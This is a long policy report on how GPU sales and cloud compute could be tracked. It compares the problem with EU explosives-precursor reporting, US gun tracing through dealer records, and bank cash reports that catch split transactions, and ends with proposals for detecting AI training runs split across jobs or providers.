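The Regulation lists five kinds of behaviour that should make a seller suspicious. Each has a rough equivalent in a GPU sale, and each would also flag honest customers.

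| Warning sign | In a GPU sale | An honest customer who fits |
|---|---|---|
| Seems unclear about the intended use | A company wants fifty cards "for AI" and won't elaborate | A start-up that is keeping its product secret |
| Seems unfamiliar with the use or can't explain it plausibly | The buyer of an eight-GPU server can't name any software it will run | A university purchasing clerk, or for a single card, a parent buying a present |
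| Wants an unusual quantity, combination or concentration | Thirty gaming cards, or a few cards with fast network switches and server racks | An animation studio |
| Won't prove identity or give an address | A customer collecting ten cards refuses to put a name on the invoice | Someone who dislikes marketing emails |
| Insists on an unusual payment method, including a lot of cash | $20,000 in banknotes | A dealer in used computers |

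Quantity is probably the most useful of these signs for GPUs, because sales records show how many were sold and the cashier doesn't have to guess whether a customer is nervous. The Moscow retailer that sold 2,000 GPUs to one cryptocurrency miner would certainly have had something to report, but many of the largest orders would come from people who, like the miner, had ordinary reasons for buying in bulk.

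The combination of products someone buys could help too, since a gamer has no need for the high-speed switches that connect servers in an AI cluster. The nearest equivalent of a chemical's concentration would be a card's computing power or memory, which a shop can look up from the model. The preamble suggests adding a note to a product's barcode data to tell staff that the product contains a precursor. A graphics card's barcode already identifies the model, so a till could prompt the cashier to ask a question when someone buys several powerful cards.

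It is harder to decide what the customer is suspected of. The EU defines a transaction as suspicious if there are reasonable grounds to think that the chemical is for making explosives illegally, but owning a hundred GPUs is legal. A shop could sensibly report a customer who seemed to be planning an illegal export, but not everyone who might own a lot of computing power, since that describes most of a reseller's best customers. Governments that want to know about legal clusters would do better to ask sellers to report large orders routinely, without accusing anyone.

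### What shop staff notice

The system has worked at least once, even though the buyers left a false name. In 2015, staff at a German shop reported a couple who had bought an unusually large amount of a controlled chemical. Police watched the couple and found a pipe bomb in their home, and the authorities called off a cycling race near Frankfurt. A court later convicted the man of weapons and related offences but did not find it proven that he had planned an attack.

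In a contrasting case, the teenager who bombed a London Underground train at Parsons Green in 2017 had ordered an ingredient from Amazon with a gift voucher he had won as a college prize. Because he bought it online, no shop assistant could notice whether he was evasive, and a voucher is not an especially suspicious way to pay. The earlier EU rules, from 2013, had not spelled out marketplaces' duties as the 2019 Regulation does.

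A good lead is useless if nobody follows it up. Months before Anders Breivik's attacks in Norway in July 2011, customs gave his name to the security service because he had bought from a Polish chemicals seller, but the service did not act on it. Breivik had also registered a farm business, which gave him an ordinary reason to order fertiliser, so asking about his trade would have reassured investigators.

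Test purchases can help measure how often staff miss a suspicious buyer, because the tester knows what the seller should have done. A few memorable cases can't show this. The National Academies' *Reducing the Threat of Improvised Explosive Device Attacks* (2018), an American scientific review, includes such "mystery shopping" among its examples of retail controls, along with staff training and reports of suspicious behaviour.

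Tests under a related British law give little reason for confidence that retailers will spot suspicious buyers. The Journal of Trading Standards' *Shops fail corrosive test purchases* (2025) reports that eight out of ten retailers in Gloucestershire illegally sold corrosive products to under-age volunteers. The tests covered only one county, and staff had to check ages rather than look for bomb-makers. But checking ages is easier, because the rule is clear and staff can ask for proof of age. Websites also have trouble enforcing clear rules. Krawec, in *A terrorist's stockroom*, found that products banned by large marketplaces could still appear in their listings.

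The number of reports is a poor substitute for these tests. It can rise because more people are trying to make bombs, because staff are better trained, or because one worried shop manager has started reporting every customer. A low number may mean that there are few suspicious buyers or that staff aren't looking for them.

The European Union (2019) concluded that its 2013 rules had helped to reduce the threat but had "not adequately prevented criminals from acquiring explosives precursors". It also noted that the amount of precursors on sale to the public had fallen. That fall is evidence about restricting sales more than about reporting suspicious purchases, but the effects of the two are hard to separate because the same law introduced both.

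### The present rules and their revision

The European Commission can add chemicals to the list without a new law, but its *Legal provisions of COM(2023)710* (2023) records that it did not use this power between July 2019 and October 2023. Its experts considered some new substances but never thought an addition necessary. A list of named graphics cards would need review every time Nvidia or AMD launched a new generation. A threshold based on computing power, like the one in the US export rules, would cover new models automatically, though manufacturers could again design cards just below it.

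The European Commission is now reconsidering the whole Regulation. It consulted the public from March to June 2025, asking about costs and fundamental rights as well as effectiveness, according to its *Marketing and use of explosives precursors*. In *Annexes to COM(2025)148* (2025), part of a security strategy, it scheduled a proposal for new rules for 2026. In its counter-terrorism agenda of February 2026, it described the review as still under way.

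The Brussels Times' *EU pushes tougher chemical rules to combat drug precursors in online trade* (2026) reports that two committees of the European Parliament backed a draft law on the ingredients of illegal drugs in November, by 85 votes to four. The law would require marketplaces to verify that sellers are authorised before publishing their listings. This would identify more sellers but, like most marketplace laws that cover used GPUs, would not by itself identify the buyers.

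### The American register that never opened

The United States planned something much closer to a full log for one chemical, ammonium nitrate. It is used as a fertiliser and was the main ingredient of the bomb that killed 168 people in Oklahoma City in 1995. In 2007 Congress ordered the Department of Homeland Security to regulate its sale, and the department published a proposal in August 2011. Buyers and sellers would have had to register, and the department would have checked their names against a terrorist watch list. Sellers would have had to verify each buyer's registration and keep a record of the sale. The department never completed the rule.

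A separate programme, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, required high-risk sites to protect dangerous chemicals from theft and attack. It never covered most shops. Some sites' security plans included checks on customers. Congress let the programme's authority lapse on July 28, 2023, which ended the government's power under it to inspect sites or enforce their plans.

Companies track chemicals through much of the supply chain, but oversight seems to weaken as the products approach the final buyer, according to Medical Xpress's (2017) summary of the National Academies' findings. The National Academies warned that a terrorist could legally buy enough from shops to make explosives. The tracking of graphics cards has a similar gap.

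The federal Office for Bombing Prevention can offer advice and support, but it is not a regulator. Its approval to use certain information forms expired in August 2023. In October 2026, the government withdrew its request to reinstate the approval without giving a reason, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *CISA Withdraws OBP ICR Reinstatement Request* (2026). American companies can still report suspicious customers voluntarily, and some do. In 2011, a chemical supplier alerted the FBI to an odd order from Khalid Aldawsari, a student in Texas, and a freight company alerted the local police. Aldawsari was planning a bombing and received a life sentence.

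### Cheap leads and mistaken reports

Supporters of light reporting can point to Aldawsari and the German couple as cases where careless buyers gave themselves away and millions of other customers didn't have to show identification. Critics can reply that a calmer buyer would have gone unnoticed, and that staff with little training will report too few people or the wrong ones. An invented example shows how both can be right.

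Suppose a chain of shops has 100,000 graphics-card customers a year, of whom 100 are secretly buying for smugglers. If staff report 30% of those 100 and 1% of everyone else, the authorities get 30 useful reports and 999 mistaken ones, so about 3% are useful. If staff are more cautious and report only 10% of the smugglers' buyers and 0.1% of everyone else, about 9% of reports are useful, but 90 of the smugglers' buyers go unreported.

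It would still take the shops little staff time. At 20 minutes each, the 1,029 reports in the first version would take about 340 hours, while recording the identity of all 100,000 customers at two minutes each would take more than 3,300. However, the authorities would have to investigate the reports, and the shops would be passing on the details of 999 honest customers, which the EU accepts interferes with their privacy.

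The mistakes would probably affect Chinese customers more than others. Most of the well-known GPU smuggling cases involve China, so a cashier who had read about them might report a Chinese student buying two cards but ignore a local man buying six. Rules based on quantity would reduce this risk, but smugglers would learn which quantity to stay below.

Suspicion reports would be useful for large, strange orders, especially those that a seller has already refused. They would be a poor way to map computing power, because a well-run company that buys 500 GPUs without raising suspicion would never appear in them. The routine form for business buyers would record that company's name, address and intended use, and its reseller probably has most of this information already.

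## Tracing a gun through dealers' records without a central register

American gun dealers record the buyer in every retail sale and keep the records themselves for as long as they stay in business. Federal law forbids a central register of guns and their owners. When police find a gun, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF), the federal agency that licenses gun dealers, therefore asks one seller after another where it went.

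Tracing guns through dealers' records is the closest existing model for tracing graphics cards, which also have serial numbers, last for years and pass through several companies before they reach a shop.

### From a serial number to a name

Makers and importers must engrave or cast a serial number on every gun. According to ATF's *National Firearms Commerce and Trafficking Assessment (NFCTA)* (2023), each licensed business that handles the gun then records its make, model and serial number, when it arrived and from whom, and when it left and to whom. A dealer who sells the gun to a member of the public also keeps a Form 4473, which identifies the buyer.

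Suppose police in Ohio find a pistol under a car seat. They send its description and serial number to ATF's National Tracing Center, usually through a website called eTrace. ATF's *National Tracing Center (NTC) Trace Request* describes the next steps. Staff check the description and look for a matching theft report or earlier trace. If they find neither, they ask the manufacturer, which looks up the serial number and names the wholesaler. The wholesaler names the dealer, the dealer finds the Form 4473, and the center sends the buyer's name to the police.

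Each company looks up one gun and discloses only the customer it sold that gun to. Many large manufacturers, importers and wholesalers let the center search their electronic records directly, but according to ATF's *National Tracing Center Fact Sheet* (2025), the center can search only by serial number and the data stays with the company.

The law gives sellers 24 hours to answer. ATF (2025) reports that a successful trace involves 3.5 licensed businesses on average and that the average trace takes 9.3 days. If every seller met the deadline, they would account for only three or four of those days, so the rest must come from late answers or the center's own work. The center aims to complete routine requests in seven days and urgent ones in 24 hours. In July 2022, a gunman attacked a parade in Highland Park, Illinois, and left his gun behind. According to ATF (2026), an urgent trace identified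 him as the gun's buyer, and police arrested him within hours.

### How often a trace finds a buyer

The center received 654,879 requests in fiscal 2025, according to ATF's *Facts and Figures for Fiscal Year 2025*. ATF's *Firearm Records Retention Periods* (2026), a proposal for new rules, reports that 477,401 traces identified a buyer that year, equal to about 73% of the number of requests. The rate is higher for guns that police recover inside the United States. It was 79.8% in 2023, with a median of 2.9 years between the last known sale and the recovery, according to ATF's *Crime Gun Tracing Updates and New Analysis*. These were still the latest national figures in February 2026, according to ATF's *Firearms Trace Data Reports*.

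ATF's *Crime Guns Recovered and Traced Within the United States and Its Territories* (2024) lists why some gun traces failed between 2017 and 2021. The main reasons have rough equivalents for graphics cards.

| Why the trace failed | Share of requests | Equivalent for a graphics card |
|---|---|---|
| Police gave an incomplete or invalid description | 7.2% | An investigator copies the part number instead of the serial number |
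| A seller's record was missing | 5.0% | The shop never scanned the serial number |
| The gun was too old | 3.4% | The seller has deleted its old files |
| The serial number was incomplete or illegible | 2.5% | Someone has peeled off the label |

Few traces failed because of missing records, even though a trace typically depends on three or four sellers. Gun businesses must by law keep the records, and ATF sometimes checks them. It carried out 8,472 compliance inspections in fiscal 2025, about one for every 15 licensees. More than half found no violations, but inspectors still recorded 40,763 failures to keep accurate, complete and timely records of guns coming in and going out.

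Homemade guns, which may have no serial number and no manufacturer to ask, are a growing problem for tracing. Police submitted 1,629 suspected homemade guns for tracing in 2017 and 19,273 in 2021, although part of the increase came from police learning to recognise and report them. A graphics card that a Chinese workshop has rebuilt on a new board poses the same problem, because no board partner has a record of that board.

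### The ban on a register

Since fiscal 1979, Congress has barred ATF from spending money to consolidate or centralise dealers' records. Congress renewed the restriction every year until making it permanent in fiscal 2012. The Firearms Owners' Protection Act of 1986 also prohibits a registry of guns, gun owners or gun sales.

Dealers generally keep their own records, but a dealer that closes without a successor must send its records to ATF within 30 days. By June 2025, ATF had about 1.3 billion images of such records and was receiving another 6.8 million records a month. It used closed dealers' records to complete 46% of the traces that police requested in 2022 and 2023. Staff can use the images to look up a serial number, but ATF has deliberately kept them unsearchable by name or text recognition.

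Some members of Congress (2026) call this archive an "illegal, digital, searchable gun registry". GAO examined it in 2016 and found that it complied with the law, but the critics have a point that this could easily change. The names are already in the images, and ordinary text-recognition software could probably extract many of them, so gun owners have to trust ATF to obey the ban.

In May 2026, partly to ease these fears, ATF proposed destroying closed dealers' records 20 or 30 years after receiving them, and letting dealers still in business discard their own sales records 20 or 30 years after each sale. ATF points out that older records are becoming less important, because the share of successful traces that relied on records more than 20 years old fell from 27% in fiscal 2014 to 11% in fiscal 2025. In *ATF Proposal Would Make Older Crime Guns Untraceable*, an article for the gun-control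 group Everytown, Parsons (2026) replies that this share still amounts to up to 50,000 requests a year. Both are right, because the total number of successful traces more than doubled while the number that relied on these older records fell only from about 57,000 to 51,000.

A similar system for graphics cards wouldn't need records that old, because few people would care about a 20-year-old card's computing power. But it would need a way to keep the records of shops that close. Nobody has to preserve a failed computer shop's sales files today, and the serial numbers in them may be lost along with the shop's computer.

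### Why the trace stops at the first buyer

A trace normally ends with the first person who bought the gun from a licensed dealer. Federal law doesn't require people who aren't in the business of selling guns to keep records when they sell one. If the first buyer sells the gun to a neighbour, who sells it to a stranger at a gun show, the dealer's Form 4473 still names only the first buyer.

In 2022 and 2023, the person found with the gun was its buyer in 12.8% of successful traces. It was someone else in 55.8%, and in the rest ATF didn't know who had possessed the gun. Among traces where ATF knew the possessor, the buyer still had the gun about 19% of the time.

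The buyer's name is still a useful lead, because police can ask the buyer what happened to the gun. After the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in Butler, Pennsylvania, in July 2024, a trace led agents to the rifle's original purchaser in a nearby town. They needed further intelligence to identify the shooter, and it arrived while they were on their way to interview the purchaser.

A gun can also return to a licensed dealer, for instance when its owner sells it to a pawnshop. The pawnshop records the next buyer, but the manufacturer's records lead only to the original dealer. ATF has a separate programme to find these later sales, which can bring the trace closer to the current owner.

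Resale would be as much of a problem for graphics cards. A trace of a used RTX 3080 might lead to someone who mined Ethereum with it in 2021. If the miner sold it on eBay, the order records might show where it went next. If the miner sold it for cash, investigators would have to rely on the miner's memory.

### Reports of multiple handgun sales

Dealers send some buyers' names to ATF before any gun turns up at a crime scene. They must file a report whenever the same person buys two or more handguns within five consecutive business days. A separate report covers certain rifles.

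If a customer buys one pistol on Monday and another on Friday, the dealer has to report both. If the customer waits until the following Monday, the dealer usually doesn't, because that is the sixth business day for a shop that opens Monday to Friday. Buying one pistol from each of two dealers also avoids a report, since each dealer counts only its own sales.

ATF's *National Tracing Center* describes these reports as an important sign of trafficking when staff compare them with traces. They can also help trace older guns that have returned to the retail market. In 2023, 9.5% of the guns that ATF traced to a buyer came from a multiple sale. Showing that people who buy several guns are more likely to supply criminals would require comparing that figure with the share of all gun sales that involve more than one gun. Inspectors recorded 6,608 failures by dealers to report multiple handgun sales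 in fiscal 2025.

Traces can widen an investigation that starts with a dealer's report. In 2023, a dealer in the Atlanta area noticed young men paying cash for military-style guns in bulk. Traces then led ATF to other dealers who had sold the same kind of gun, and to more people buying on someone else's behalf. ATF traced about 116 guns during the investigation, and prosecutors charged nine people in a scheme to smuggle guns to a Mexican cartel.

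A computer shop could easily apply a threshold counted in units, because it can count the graphics cards it sells without asking what they are for. Two cards in a week would be too low, since a parent might buy one for each child. A more sensible rule might require a report when one customer buys at least ten powerful GPUs within 30 days, including those inside servers.

Under this rule, the animation studio that needed 24 cards would appear in one report under its own name. It would avoid the delays of a purchase limit and the implied accusation of a suspicion report. But the rule would count units, as a purchase limit does, and the number of units is only a rough guide to computing power.

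### Tracing a graphics card

Suppose German customs officers find an RTX 5090 made by MSI in a smuggled shipment, with the serial number still legible on its label. If everyone along the way kept good records, the officers could trace it the same way as the pistol in Ohio.

| Who has the record | What it shows | Where the trace can break |
|---|---|---|
| MSI | A distributor in Hamburg received this card in March | MSI recorded which model was on the pallet, but not which cards |
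| Distributor | A shop in Cologne received it a week later | The warehouse scanned only the retail barcode |
| Shop | It sold the card on April 20 | The cashier never scanned the serial number |
| Receipt | The buyer's name and address | The buyer paid cash and gave no name |

The shop is probably the seller least likely to have recorded the card's serial number. If it didn't, but sold 15 cards of that model between the delivery and the day customs found this one, the investigators still have only 15 receipts to check. If the distributor hadn't recorded serial numbers either, and had sent 400 of these cards to 30 shops, the investigators would have to contact all 30 and check up to 400 sales.

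Small gaps add up quickly. Imagine that MSI can identify the distributor 99% of the time, the distributor can identify the shop 80% of the time, the shop can find the right receipt 50% of the time, and 70% of receipts identify the buyer. The chance that the whole trace succeeds is

0.99 × 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.70 ≈ 28%

If every shop scanned serial numbers, the figure would double to about 55%. These percentages are invented, but they illustrate why requiring scans at the till could help more than better factory records.

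A warranty registration or repair return might let the investigators skip most of these steps, because MSI could already have the owner's name and address next to the serial number. But none of these companies is legally required to answer within 24 hours, as gun dealers are. MSI is based in Taiwan, so German investigators might also need help from another government.

### A trace needs a GPU that somebody has already found

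Every trace starts with a recovered object, such as a pistol under a car seat or a graphics card in a smuggler's crate. Someone mapping computing power has no such object to start from, because they are looking for GPUs that nobody has found yet.

Tracing and mapping use much the same records but search them in opposite directions. To find out who bought one pistol, ATF needs answers from three or four companies. To find out how many guns one person in Ohio has bought, it would have to ask every dealer who might have sold one, and the United States has about 52,000 licensed dealers and pawnbrokers. With a central list sorted by buyer, ATF could find out in seconds, but the gun laws forbid such a list.

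Tracing every graphics card isn't practical. At the rate ATF receives gun trace requests, it would take about 19 years to trace the 12.5 million cards that manufacturers shipped in the second quarter of 2026. Automated searches could be much faster, but by tracing every card the companies would be building a central register.

The traces investigators request would give a distorted picture of who owns guns. ATF warns that the guns it traces are not a random sample of the guns criminals use. Similarly, the graphics cards that customs officers seize would reveal a lot about careless smugglers but almost nothing about ordinary buyers such as architecture firms.

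An analyst could avoid that bias by picking serial numbers at random from board partners' production lists and tracing those cards forward to their buyers. If every trace succeeded, a sample of 1,000 cards would show what share went to businesses, to within about three percentage points. But the sample would probably miss any particular cluster. If the board partners had made 10 million cards, a company that owned 200 of them would have about a 2% chance of appearing in the sample.

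## Bank reports of large cash payments and the detection of split transactions

American gun dealers each count only their own sales, so a buyer can avoid a multiple-sale report by visiting several shops. Banks must report large cash payments to the government, and for decades some customers have used the same trick, splitting their payments to stay below the limit. Banks therefore have to add up some smaller payments and report others that look deliberately split. Splitting payments to avoid a report is a crime.

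### Two kinds of report

A bank must file a currency transaction report when a customer deposits or withdraws more than $10,000 in cash in one business day. Casinos and money services businesses, such as currency exchanges, must also report cash transactions above this threshold. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), part of the US Treasury.

GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) describes the usual steps. The bank's software detects when a customer's cash transactions exceed $10,000. Staff check the identity of the person handling the cash and record their name, address and taxpayer number. If that person is acting for someone else, such as an employer, staff record the other party's details too. The bank then files the report electronically, even if it has no suspicions.

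Since 1987, banks have had to add together same-day transactions that they know are by or for the same person. A customer who deposits $9,000 at one branch in the morning and $9,000 at another in the afternoon therefore triggers a report. Depositing $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday doesn't, and neither does depositing $9,000 at each of two banks.

Those deposits may still lead to a suspicious activity report, which Congress authorised in 1992. Banks must file one if they suspect that a transaction involves a crime or that a customer is trying to avoid a cash report. The threshold is $2,000 or $5,000, depending on the circumstances, according to the Senate Banking Committee (2025). The requirement covers bank transfers as well as cash.

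Suspicious activity reports depend on judgement, as do the reports European shops make about buyers of explosives ingredients. But a bank can compare a payment with years of the customer's earlier ones, while a cashier may have only a few minutes to form an impression.

### Why the splitting itself is a crime

In 1986, Congress made structuring, which means splitting up a cash payment to avoid a bank report, a federal offence even if the money is legal. The offence depends on the customer's reason for splitting the payment. A shop that takes $9,000 in a day can legally deposit $9,000, but holding back part of a larger sum to avoid the report is illegal. Without this offence, a money launderer could lawfully make ten deposits of $9,000.

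People can also commit the offence simply to avoid paperwork. Many bank representatives told GAO that some customers who are uncomfortable giving personal details cancel a large transaction or break it up. The bank may then have to report them as suspicious.

Civil forfeiture lets the government take money without first convicting its owner, and it has badly hurt some small businesses. In 2013 the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) seized about $33,000 from Carole Hinders, who ran a Mexican restaurant in Iowa and regularly made cash deposits of less than $10,000. She said her mother had told her that small deposits saved the bank paperwork. Prosecutors dropped the case in December 2014.

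The IRS also seized more than $35,000 from Terry Dehko's family grocery in Michigan in 2013. The family's insurance covered cash theft only up to $10,000, so they had a good reason to deposit cash before it reached that amount. The government later returned the money.

In 2017 the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration reviewed a sample of structuring seizures and found that about nine in ten involved money that had been earned legally. The IRS had already promised in 2014 to stop most seizures of legally earned money. A 2019 law allows the IRS to seize money for structuring only if the money came from an illegal source or the owner was hiding another crime.

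A ban on splitting GPU purchases would need similar protection from the start. An animation studio that needs 24 cards might buy eight from each of three shops because no single shop has enough in stock. Its orders would look just like those of a buyer trying to stay below a ten-card limit.

### Cash sales in a computer shop

Businesses other than banks, including shops that sell graphics cards, must file Form 8300 within 15 days of receiving more than $10,000 in cash in one sale or several related ones. The business records the buyer's name, address and taxpayer number on the form, along with a specific description of the goods. The description includes any serial number, which ordinary GPU sales records often lack.

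Purchases by the same buyer within 24 hours count as related. Later purchases also count if the shop knows, or has reason to know, that they belong to a connected series. The shop can voluntarily report a suspicious payment below the reporting threshold. The structuring offence applies to buyers who split purchases to avoid the form.

Five GeForce RTX 5090 gaming cards cost $9,995 at their launch price of $1,999 each. In Oregon, which has no sales tax, a buyer could pay for them in cash without the shop having to file a form. If the buyer returned that afternoon for a sixth, the total would reach $11,994 and the shop would have to file one.

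If the buyer paid by card or bank transfer instead, the shop wouldn't have to file Form 8300, however many GPUs it sold. Companies seldom pay for expensive equipment in physical cash, so the form is a poor source for mapping computing power. The more than $20 million that Tommy Shad English allegedly paid for servers almost certainly went through a bank.

Banks can report such transfers as suspicious. In November 2023, FinCEN and the export-control agency BIS asked banks to add a keyword to reports of suspected export-control evasion. But records of bank transfers, like those of card payments, normally do not list the goods purchased.

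### How investigators use the reports

Banks and other institutions filed 20.9 million cash reports in fiscal 2023, up from 12.9 million in 2002. GAO found that investigators had opened, through FinCEN's website, only 5.4% of the 167 million reports filed over ten years. Some agencies also download reports into their own systems. In 2023, investigators opened less than 3% of the ten years' reports through the website and most of those systems combined.

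These percentages are only a rough measure of use. One agency's system counts a report as opened whenever a page containing it loads, even if nobody reads it. On FinCEN's website, investigators can read some details in the search results without opening the report.

Some types of business produce more useful reports than others. The following figures leave out the FBI's internal system.

| Who filed the report | Reports filed, fiscal 2019–2023 | Share that investigators opened in 2023 |
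|---|---|---|
| Banks and other depository institutions | 77.8 million | 2.7% |
| Casinos | 8.3 million | 4.3% |
| Money services businesses | 3.0 million | 9.8% |

Investigators opened reports about restaurants and petrol stations even less often than the average report. These businesses handle a lot of cash for ordinary reasons. Well-known workstation builders might be the equivalent in a GPU reporting system, since they would constantly reach a ten-card threshold and reports about them would rarely surprise anyone.

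Investigators search the reports when they already have a suspect, so the reports can be useful even though few are opened. In GAO's survey, an estimated 91% of law enforcement agencies considered them important to investigations or prosecutions. But 90% could have used suspicious activity reports instead, and 64% could have done so about as efficiently.

The IRS's *Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) Metrics FY25* (2026) shows how often the agency's criminal investigators, who use BSA data heavily, found reports on the main subject of an investigation. Of the investigations they opened in fiscal 2025, 66.8% had a cash report on that person, 79.7% had a suspicious activity report, and 11.5% had a Form 8300. These figures show how often investigators had a report to consult, but not whether it helped them. Many people who run cash businesses would have a report on file anyway.

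The reports led directly to far fewer cases. About 11.7% of investigations began with a filing of some kind. Of those, 89.3% began with a suspicious activity report, 9.2% with a cash report (about 1% of all investigations), and 1.5% with a Form 8300. Judgement-based reports were therefore much better at producing new leads than automatic ones, which mainly added information about people already under suspicion.

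Automatic reports may also help indirectly. Officials told GAO that criminals who know about the $10,000 limit change their behaviour to avoid it, which can expose them in other ways. Financial institutions reported more than 900,000 instances of structuring a year from 2019 to 2023. This effect would be less useful for mapping computing power, because police can treat an attempt to avoid a report as a lead, but an analyst counting GPUs needs to know how many the buyer bought.

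### Raising the threshold

The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in 1972 and has never adjusted it for inflation. With that adjustment, the threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023, high enough to eliminate at least 90% of reports. Even doubling it to $20,000 would have eliminated 65%.

Banks want fewer reports because each one costs money. GAO used FinCEN's estimates to calculate an average cost of $3.40 per report, but some banks and credit unions estimated between $10 and $81. At 20.9 million reports a year, the total would be between $71 million and $1.7 billion.

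The *STREAMLINE Act* (2025), a bill by Republican U.S. senators, would raise the cash threshold to $30,000 and adjust it for inflation every five years. It would raise the threshold for Form 8300 by the same amount, so a buyer could pay cash for fifteen RTX 5090s at the launch price without a report. It would also raise the minimums for suspicious activity reports from $2,000 to $3,000 and from $5,000 to $10,000.

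Pressure on the Treasury to raise the thresholds increased during 2026. According to the law firm Orrick (2026), Republican congressman Warren Davidson and other lawmakers urged FinCEN in June to raise them, citing an estimate that complying with the wider anti-money-laundering law costs the financial sector $59 billion a year. In July, FinCEN's director said that the thresholds might rise, according to Roland's *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties* (2026). PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that the department was considering higher thresholds and might take into account how long a bank had known a customer.

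Most law enforcement agencies want to keep the present limit. An estimated 76% told GAO that raising it would make it harder to fight crime. At least 46% of the IRS's criminal investigations in fiscal 2025 involved someone with a cash report for less than $20,000, so a higher limit would remove information that investigators sometimes look up.

FinCEN has also lowered the reporting threshold in places where it expects more crime. PolicyRisk's *Border Cash Transactions Now Under Stricter Federal Watch* describes an order that required money services businesses in certain border areas to report cash transactions of $1,000 or more. The order covered March 7 to September 2, 2026.

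A threshold for graphics cards would also go out of date. Inflation brings more ordinary payments above a fixed dollar limit over time, while a limit of ten cards would represent more computing power as each new generation gets faster. If GPU speed doubled every two years, ten new cards in 2036 would have as much computing power as 320 cards today.

### Sixty cards from ten shops

Under a rule modelled on gun dealers' reports, a shop would report anyone who bought ten powerful GPUs within 30 days. A buyer could avoid being reported by visiting ten shops in a week and buying six GPUs from each with a payment card. Combining the shops' sales records would reveal that one customer had bought 60.

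The rules for banks wouldn't solve this problem by themselves. Each bank adds up only its own transactions, so someone who deposits $6,000 at each of ten banks triggers no automatic report, and FinCEN receives no cash reports that would reveal the $60,000 total. A system for detecting split GPU purchases would need to record small purchases too, as the American database of cold medicine sales does.

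Combining the records takes three things.

| What it takes | How it works for the 60 cards | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| A common identifier for the buyer | All ten shops record the same tax or company registration number | The buyer uses several companies |
| A time window | All ten purchases fall within 30 days | A patient buyer takes nine cards every 31 days |
| Someone entitled to combine the data | An agency or other authorised body receives all ten records | Privacy or competition law stops the shops from sharing them |

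The identifier creates the most work for ordinary customers. A shop has to identify a buyer at the first purchase, because it can't know whether the buyer will return. Banks face a similar problem with same-day transactions. One large bank told GAO that it collects details from anyone handling $500 or more in cash, although most of those transactions never lead to a report.

A GPU rule could spare most gamers from showing identification by requiring it only from people who buy at least three cards at once. But a buyer could avoid this by buying two cards from each of 30 shops. Shops could instead identify buyers from the delivery and company account details they already have. This would miss some shop-counter purchases but wouldn't require gamers to show identification.

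Choosing the time window involves a similar compromise. Someone who bought nine cards every 31 days would have 108 within a year without ever exceeding the 30-day limit. A one-year window would flag that buyer at the second purchase. It would also flag a small studio that replaced one card a month, so a longer window would probably need a higher limit.

Some banks would rather let the government combine the data. Six of the 13 banks and credit unions that GAO interviewed said that sending FinCEN data on every cash transaction, instead of filing reports, would reduce their work the most. Computer shops might also find it easier to send an automatic sales file than to decide which customers to report. But the government would then have a database of mostly ordinary purchases, and the privacy groups GAO interviewed feared the same result for cash transactions.

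Even a well-run pool couldn't detect ten friends who each bought six cards for the same person. They would be real people with different tax numbers, like the recruited buyers of cold medicine.

### The banking model for cloud companies

AI researchers have proposed similar checks for companies that rent out GPUs. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) recommended that the US government require these companies to identify customers who use enough computing power to train the most advanced AI models. The companies would also find out who owned each customer, keep records and report high-risk customers to the government.

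The threshold would be a total number of calculations, which a cloud company can estimate from its bills:

total calculations = number of GPUs × seconds rented × calculations per second

Nvidia's H100 can perform up to about 989 trillion 16-bit calculations a second, so a customer that rents 1,000 H100s for 100 days can perform at most about 8.5 × 10²⁴ calculations. The true number will be lower because GPUs rarely run at full speed, but the company renting out the GPUs can calculate this maximum without looking at the customer's code or data.

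Egan and Heim suggested warning customers at 50% and 80% of the threshold, and cutting off access for any customer that crossed it without completing the checks. They expected this to affect few customers, because most AI projects need either far less computing power than the threshold or far more.

Egan and Heim also drew two warnings from banking. Regulators hardly enforced the cash-reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 then led to many more reports, but also to more attempts at evasion. Cloud customers might similarly split a large project among several companies. Egan and Heim therefore wanted cloud companies to share information, though US competition law might restrict this. Private set intersection could help, since this cryptographic method lets companies find the customers they have in common without revealing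 the rest of their lists.

The government took up part of the idea. President Biden signed an executive order on October 30, 2023, and in January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that US cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report those who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finished the rule when President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. The revocation did not by itself end the proposed identity checks, because they also rested on an order that Trump had signed in January 2021.

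Egan and Heim hoped that a new rule requiring companies to report their owners to FinCEN would make it harder to hide behind shell companies. But in March 2025, FinCEN exempted about 99% of the entities it had covered, according to GAO. Cloud companies would now have to find out more about their customers' owners themselves.

Cloud companies do have much better information than retailers about how customers use GPUs.

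| Question | What a retailer knows | What a cloud company knows |
|---|---|---|
| How many GPUs does the customer have? | How many it sold to the customer | How many the customer is renting from it now |
| How long do they run? | Nothing | The hours on the bill |
| Are they working together? | Nothing, though an order for network equipment may be a clue | How much data passes between the servers |
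| Where are they? | A delivery address, at best | The data centre |
| Can the seller stop their use? | No | Yes, by ending access |

A cloud company may not know who is using the GPUs, because a customer can rent them out to someone else. It also does not normally know exactly what the GPUs are computing.

### Finding a split training run

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) applies the idea of structuring to AI training. A developer could split a large training run into consecutive jobs, each starting from the partly trained model that the previous job produced. The developer could also run several jobs at once under different accounts and have them exchange updates, or disguise the training as something else, such as a weather simulation.

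The method first checks each job against limits on its total calculations, its speed and the capacity of the connections between its servers. It classifies a job that exceeds all three limits as training, and one that exceeds only one or two as possible training. Adding fake activity doesn't help the developer, because it can't reduce the resources the training needs.

The next step is to add up each customer's suspicious jobs, combining consecutive jobs and any simultaneous jobs that exchange more than a set amount of data. If the total number of calculations or the average speed is too high, someone inspects the customer.

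For example, renting 1,000 H100s for 100 days provides well under 10²⁶ calculations, the threshold at which Biden's order required developers to report a training run. Twelve such jobs add up to about 1.03 × 10²⁶, just above the threshold. If the jobs are spread over several cloud companies, somebody has to combine the companies' records to find all twelve. Seferis and Fist suggest using customer codes instead of names to protect privacy.

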